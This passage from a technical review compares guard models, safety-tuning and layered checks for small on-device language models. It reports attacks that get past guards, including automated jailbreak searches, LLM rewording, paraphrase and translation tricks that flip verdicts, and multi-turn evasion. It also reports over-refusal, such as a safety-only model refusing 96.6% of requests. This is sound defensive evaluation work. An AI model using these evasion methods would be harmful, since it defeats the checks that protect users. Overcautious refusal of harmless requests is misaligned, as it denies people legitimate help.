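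*HalluGuard* (2025) compares several small checkers, including IBM's Granite Guardian. The scores are balanced accuracy, which is the average of a checker's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported ones. Guessing scores 50%. The RAGTruth test compares claims with retrieved documents. The last column assumes 4 bits per weight.

| | Parameters (billions) | Average | RAGTruth | Memory for weights |
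|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalluGuard-4B | 4 | 75.7% | 84.0% | 2 GB |
| MiniCheck-7B | 7 | 77.4% | 84.0% | 3.5 GB |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 8 | 76.5% | 82.2% | 4 GB |

Even the smallest needs more than twice as much memory as a 3-billion-parameter generator at 2 bits per weight. HalluGuard-4B also writes out its reasoning before the verdict. At 20 tokens a second, 200 tokens of reasoning would take 10 seconds. The general Qwen model that HalluGuard-4B came from scored 73.8%, so its specialized training added only about 2 points.

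These checkers would raise many false alarms. Suppose a phone writes 1,000 summaries and 862 are fully supported, the rate that Pandey and colleagues measured for Apple's model. A checker that is right 84% of the time on both supported and unsupported summaries would catch 116 of the 138 unsupported ones, but would also reject 138 of the 862 supported ones. Any false alarms from the harm guard would add to that number.

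Blocking may be acceptable for notifications, because the phone can show the original alerts whenever the checker rejects a summary. The user loses a little convenience but still gets accurate text. A question about history or medicine has no such fallback, and often there is no source text to check the answer against.

For those questions, Pandey and colleagues had Apple's model answer each one five times and withheld the answer if the five disagreed too much. On false-premise questions, the rate of confidently invented answers fell from 75.0% to 2.6%. On 103 factual questions, the model without the check gave 44 correct answers and 59 confident wrong ones. The check withheld 54 of the wrong answers but also 20 of the correct ones, leaving 24 correct answers and 5 wrong ones.

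The five-answer check needs no second model, but it requires up to five times as much generation, which uses more battery and time. It also fails if the model repeats the same mistake. In Pandey and colleagues' tests, it reached an AUC of 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on mathematics, while no signal from a single answer exceeded 0.68. The hallucination check in SafeShield, the system by Zhou and colleagues, has an AUC of 0.723.

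### Why care has to come from the generator

None of these checkers writes a better answer. An app can rerun the generator until an answer passes the check, but this works only if the generator sometimes writes a good answer. If one attempt in five is good, five independent attempts have a 67% chance of producing at least one good answer. If only one in fifty is good, the chance is about 10%.

The app would also need a checker that can tell a kind, useful reply from a tactless one. Training it would take many examples of both. A developer with those examples could train the generator on them directly, without storing a second model or making the user wait for repeated attempts.

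In an emergency, a guard model can trigger a fixed message with a helpline number, which may be safer than anything a small model generates. But most people who write about a bad day are not in an emergency. Developers can ask for empathy in the system prompt, as Apple suggests for its diary app, though a model that has learned only to summarise and redraft will have little skill at expressing it.

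A generator doesn't necessarily need refusal training to comfort someone or correct a false belief. DirectRefusal trains a model to decline harmful requests immediately, which teaches it neither skill. A developer could leave refusals to a guard and still include conversations about grief, illness and mistaken facts in the generator's ordinary instruction training. The generator would need careful preparation for these sensitive conversations, even if it is otherwise lightly tuned, because the guard lets them through.

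## How much harm gets through with a guard, with safety-tuning and with both

When a request is plainly harmful, a guard and a safety-tuned generator have the same job, so researchers can compare how much harm each lets through. The most direct comparison used one generator with 4 billion parameters. Safety-tuning made the generator about as safe as a guard did when it answered immediately, and safer than a guard did when it reasoned first.

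### One generator, tuned or guarded

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes two ways of using the guard with Qwen3-4B. In the first, the researchers used the guard's verdicts as rewards during safety-tuning. In the second, they left Qwen3-4B's weights unchanged and ran the streaming guard alongside it. The table shows the percentage of safe answers to 2,000 harmful prompts from the WildJailbreak collection. A large Qwen model and the WildGuard classifier each judged the answers.

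| | Immediate answer: Qwen judge | Immediate answer: WildGuard | With reasoning: Qwen judge | With reasoning: WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 47.5 | 64.7 | 43.8 | 59.0 |
| With safety-tuning | 86.5 | 98.1 | 83.4 | 97.4 |
| With a streaming guard | 85.7 | 95.7 | 72.0 | 88.9 |

The gap between the tuned and guarded models depends heavily on the judge. The Qwen judge classified 13.5% of the tuned model's immediate answers and 14.3% of the guarded model's as unsafe, which is nearly a tie. With WildGuard as the judge, the rates were 1.9% and 4.3%, so the guarded model's was more than twice as high.

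The reward for safety-tuning penalised unsafe answers most, refusals less, and otherwise depended on how helpful the answer was. A model trained only for safety was 99.7% safe but refused 96.6% of requests. The model trained with the full reward refused 5.3%, fewer than before tuning, so it had apparently learned to give harmless answers to most harmful prompts. For example, when asked for a thriller plot about a staged accident, it wrote about the character's motives and left out the method.

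When the guard flagged text, the system went back, steered the generator towards a safer continuation and let it try again, up to five times, rather than simply blocking the answer. This added an average delay of 70 tokens for immediate answers and 101 for answers with reasoning, or about 3.5 and 5 seconds at 20 tokens a second. The guard also had 4 billion parameters, so it would roughly double the memory needed for weights. In this comparison, safety-tuning is clearly the better choice for a phone.

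The researchers report no test of the tuned model together with the guard. Adding the same guard would probably help less than its results with the untuned model suggest. The tuned model had learned to produce answers that this guard classifies as safe, so the guard is likely to miss many of the harmful answers that remain. A guard with different training would be a better second layer.

### Guards around weakly tuned models

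Qwen3-4B had some safety training from the start. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) come closer to testing a guard without safety-tuning. They put an 8-billion-parameter guard around Vicuna, a chat model with weak safety-tuning, and Llama 2 Chat, which has much more. Both are 7-billion-parameter models built from the same Llama 2 base model.

For each of 100 harmful requests, the researchers searched automatically for wording that would get a harmful answer past each system. They ran the search three times, for 300 attempts per system. The table's last column shows how often each system failed to answer 100 harmless prompts on similar subjects.

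| | Successful attacks | Harmless prompts refused or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna alone | 74% | 8% |
| Vicuna with the guard | 3% | 26% |
| Llama 2 Chat alone | 14.7% | 50% |
| Llama 2 Chat with the guard | 1.3% | at least 53% |

The guarded Vicuna did better than Llama 2 Chat alone on both measures. This is the best result for the pure design in any of these studies, though Llama 2 Chat is an old model that refuses far more harmless requests than a well-tuned current one. Llama 2 Chat's 14.7% attack success rate is probably too low, because prompts developed to attack it behind a different safeguard worked 42% of the time on the model alone.

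The result also depends heavily on the attack. In a second experiment, another language model reworded the request based on each reply. This attack succeeded against Vicuna 22% of the time without the guard and 19% with it, using about a thirtieth as many attempts as the first search. The guard detected the elaborate prompts from the first search but apparently misclassified many of the reworded requests as harmless, and a lightly tuned generator would not stop those either.

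These figures also allow a rough check of the earlier formula, in which the share of harmful requests that succeed is h × m. With the guard, 9 attacks on Vicuna succeeded, compared with 222 without it, so m is about 4%. For Llama 2 Chat, the counts were 4 and 44, so m is about 9%. The harmful answers that remain after safety-tuning may be harder for a guard to catch, but four successes are too few to be sure, and the attacks on the guarded and unguarded systems used different prompts.

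Evidence for smaller systems is thinner. LiteLMGuard's tests included three small generators that refused very little, and about one AutoDAN attack in six still succeeded. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a cybersecurity model released with no dedicated safety training beyond basic instruction-tuning. Its developers recommend adding Llama Guard, but leave that to whoever builds the app.

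A developer can also make an untuned model safer without adding a second model. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) makes a small permanent edit to a model's weights that strengthens a direction in its internal activity associated with safety. The share of safe responses from an "uncensored" Qwen model with 3 billion parameters rose from 50% to 86%, with no reported loss of usefulness. A good guard might stop more harm than the edit does, but the edit takes up no extra memory, and the developer could still add a guard.

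### SafeShield and a generator that already refuses

Zhou and colleagues ran the most detailed study of checks around a small generator. They tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct alone, with SafeShield (their system of input and output checks), and with NeMo Guardrails (Nvidia's toolkit for adding checks to language models), using 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts.

| | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts allowed |
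|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone | 69% | 98.5% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 52% | 100% |
| SafeShield | 88% | 89.5% |

Adding NeMo Guardrails lowered the share of harmful prompts blocked, probably because the researchers counted a prompt as blocked by a guarded system only when a check stopped it, not when the generator itself refused. If so, the generator would still have refused some of the 12% that passed SafeShield's checks.

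On 400 HarmBench requests, the researchers removed parts of the system in turn and counted how many requests got an unsafe answer.

| | Successful attacks | Average time per request |
|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 15.75% | 2.5 s |
| Full SafeShield | 0.25% | 0.3 s |
| Without the input check | 6.75% | 4.0 s |
| Without the output check | 0.25% | 0.3 s |
| Without either check | 16.5% | 2.4 s |

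With the full system, one harmful request succeeded, compared with 63 for the generator alone. The input check accounted for nearly all of the reduction, and it also made the system faster by stopping most requests before the generator started. The output check reduced successes from 66 to 27 by itself but prevented no more when the input check was also running. HarmBench may be too easy to show the output check's value, since most of its requests are openly harmful. A list of forbidden patterns can also fit a well-known public collection of requests much better than it fits what people type on their phones.

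The system intercepted 81.5% of harmful requests when it enforced the input check's verdicts, but only 54.0% when it just recorded them. (The first figure is below 88% because the researchers had switched off two of the output checks.) Enforcing the verdicts added almost no false alarms, as the share of harmless requests blocked rose only from 9.5% to 10.0%.

Zhou and colleagues also built a suite of 600 scenarios, partly from public tests, and SafeShield handled 498 of them correctly.

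| | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful or adversarial requests | 195 | 240 |
| Safety of the answer | 84 | 120 |
| Invented facts | 102 | 105 |
| Use of retrieved documents | 75 | 90 |
| Harmless requests | 42 | 45 |

The score was lowest for the safety of answers, where the errors included comparisons of protected groups and prejudice presented as science. Recognising such content requires judging what a text implies, which a pattern list can't do. The system also blocked 104 of 107 prompts that the researchers had written by hand to evade it, but none came from an attacker who could study the system's responses and adapt.

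The main limitation is that Qwen already refuses most harmful requests, so the study measures what the checks add to a safety-tuned model. It can't show how much harm SafeShield would let through if it guarded a model that answers everything.

### Why miss rates don't simply multiply

Suppose two layers each miss 15% of harmful requests. If their errors are independent, the second layer misses 15% of the requests the first one missed, so 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% get through. If they miss exactly the same requests, 15% still get through.

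Alotaibi and Ahmed give the general formula. If the layers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the same requests, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, both miss

p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two layers each miss 15% of harmful requests and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, 6.1% of harmful requests get past both. That is almost three times the 2.25% expected if the misses were independent, but the second layer still cuts the number of harmful requests that succeed by more than half.

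SafeShield's checks missed 12% of the harmful prompts, and the generator alone failed to refuse 31%. With both in place, 3.7% of the harmful prompts would get through if the errors were independent, or 12% if the generator complied with everything the checks missed.

Layers that share no code can still make errors on the same requests, because some requests are harder for every layer. If 20% of harmful requests are subtle, and each layer misses 60% of those but only 3.75% of the obvious ones, each layer misses 15% overall. Even if the layers' errors are independent within each group, 7.3% of harmful requests get past both layers, and nearly all of those are subtle. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's main experiment, differences in difficulty accounted for 71% of the correlation between safeguards other than the guard.

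Layers that work in different ways can fail almost independently. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested checks on the actions of AI agents, such as deleting a database. Two language models each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions, and 5.2% got past both, nearly five times the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. Fixed rules missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of those models, close to the expected 1.4%.

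A layer's accuracy by itself did not reliably predict how much it added to the other layers. When Yang counted only outright blocks as catches, extra rules lowered the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught none of the actions that the language models had jointly missed. A crude list of 50 patterns caught a few of those, although it missed 85.7% of dangerous actions by itself. No attacker tried to evade the checks in these tests, and the rules missed 52.9% on one unfamiliar set of actions. The results still support Apple's use of simple word lists alongside a guard model, and they count against relying on two similar guards.

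Safeguards can also interfere with each other. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined six weaker safeguards without the guard model. They expected 47% of attacks to succeed, based on tests of each safeguard alone, but 57% did. The combination of all seven, including the guard, refused or blocked 83% of harmless prompts, though only 60% had failed under at least one safeguard tested alone. A developer therefore has to test the assembled system, with harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

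### Small guards on unfamiliar topics

Even a good small guard misses many harmful answers. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) presents a 0.8-billion-parameter guard that checks answers. On the WildGuard test, it wrongly flags only 4.9% of harmless answers but misses 30.1% of harmful ones. If it screened a model that complied with every request, about three in ten harmful answers like those in the test would reach the user.

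Guards may do much worse on requests unlike those in public tests. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones, many of which presented a harmful aim as research or business. The table shows accuracy for some of these guards and the share of all harmless prompts each one passed.

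| | Public prompts | New prompts | Harmless prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 64.1% |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 97.3% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 94.3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 95.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91.2% |

Young concludes that smaller guards may generalise better and names Llama Guard 3-1B and Granite Guardian 3.2-5B as possible choices for new attacks. However, their scores on the new prompts may instead reflect how readily they flag any prompt. Both guards flagged more than a third of harmless prompts (last column), and 135 of the 145 new prompts counted as harmful, so a guard that flagged half of all prompts at random would also score about 50%.

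The fall in Qwen3Guard's accuracy is harder to dismiss. The labels may exaggerate it, because one of the new prompts asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, a question many developers would want an assistant to answer. The guard may also have seen some of the public prompts during training. The two sizes of ShieldGemma perform similarly on the new prompts, so a larger guard doesn't seem to solve this problem.

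Young also found that two guards sometimes answered the harmful request instead of classifying it, in 13.6% and 11.1% of responses. An app should never display a guard's output and should treat anything other than a valid verdict as a block. Meta's compressed Llama Guard avoids the problem because it can output only the 20 tokens it needs for a verdict.

### Reworded text

A small change of wording can reverse a guard's verdict. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) describe a guard that scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 for safety but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at 0.41. They had a language model paraphrase answers and counted how often at least one paraphrase changed the verdict, separately for answers the guard had rated clearly unsafe, ambiguous and clearly safe. The table gives the average of these three rates before and after extra training.

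| | Verdict changed: before | Verdict changed: after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 50.9% | 18.2% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 44.5% | 24.7% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2 billion | 28.4% | 15.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8 billion | 27.9% | 9.1% |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | 35.0% | 6.5% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 29.8% | 15.7% |

The small guards were only slightly less consistent at first. The averages overstate how common the problem is, because the verdict changed for fewer than 1% of the clearly safe answers. Changes on clearly unsafe answers matter more, since they let harm through. The small Llama Guard changed its verdict on 75% of these answers and the large one on 50%, though some of these rates may be based on only a few answers.

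The extra training needs no human labels. It teaches the guard to give every paraphrase of an answer the same score, usually a cautious one. Using the plain average as the target made verdicts change even less often, but the guards drifted towards calling everything safe and became less accurate. With the cautious target, five of the six guards became more accurate on a standard test, and the sixth barely changed.

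This training can improve a phone-sized guard with few resources, but the benefit doesn't fully extend to unfamiliar styles. When the paraphrases imitated pirates or legal documents, the larger Granite Guardian's verdict changed on 26.9% of clearly safe answers after the training, up from 18.9% before.

Outsiders have also defeated filters in finished products. SecurityWeek's *Apple Intelligence AI Guardrails Bypassed in New Attack* reports that researchers got past the safeguards on Apple's on-device model in most of their tests. They told Apple in October 2025, and Apple added protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4.

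### Other languages and long conversations

Small guards fall furthest behind large ones in less common languages. On the RTP-LX prompts, in strict mode, the smallest Qwen3Guard's F1 is 0.02 below the largest's in English, but 0.12 below on average in 30 less common languages. The gap is smaller for answers, so a phone maker with room only for a small guard might do better to check answers rather than prompts in these languages.

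Translating a request can also change a guard's verdict on the same action. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guards for AI agents on 1,220 actions, translating only the user's request. Among guards below 13 billion parameters, translation into French changed 1.5% of verdicts beyond the normal variation, and translation into Amharic 4.4%.

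When the request was translated, only guards below 10 billion parameters missed significantly more attacks, with the worst losing 7.4 points of recall in Amharic. Several guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters instead blocked more harmless actions, by up to 5 points. Testing only in English would miss both problems. Rewording the request in English had less effect than translating it, and for general-purpose models it changed at most 1.4% of verdicts beyond the normal variation. This doesn't contradict Pinneri and Louizos, who reworded the very text that the guard had to classify.

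Long conversations are the largest gap in the evidence. Young tested single messages, as did Alotaibi and Ahmed, and SafeShield processes each request separately. Young notes that attacks spread over several messages are reportedly very effective against guards. Each message can look harmless by itself, so the guard has to read the earlier ones too. Reading them takes time and memory on a phone, and the phone version of Shieldstral accepts only 4,096 tokens. Once a conversation exceeds that limit, the app has to leave out part of it, possibly the message that made the latest request dangerous.
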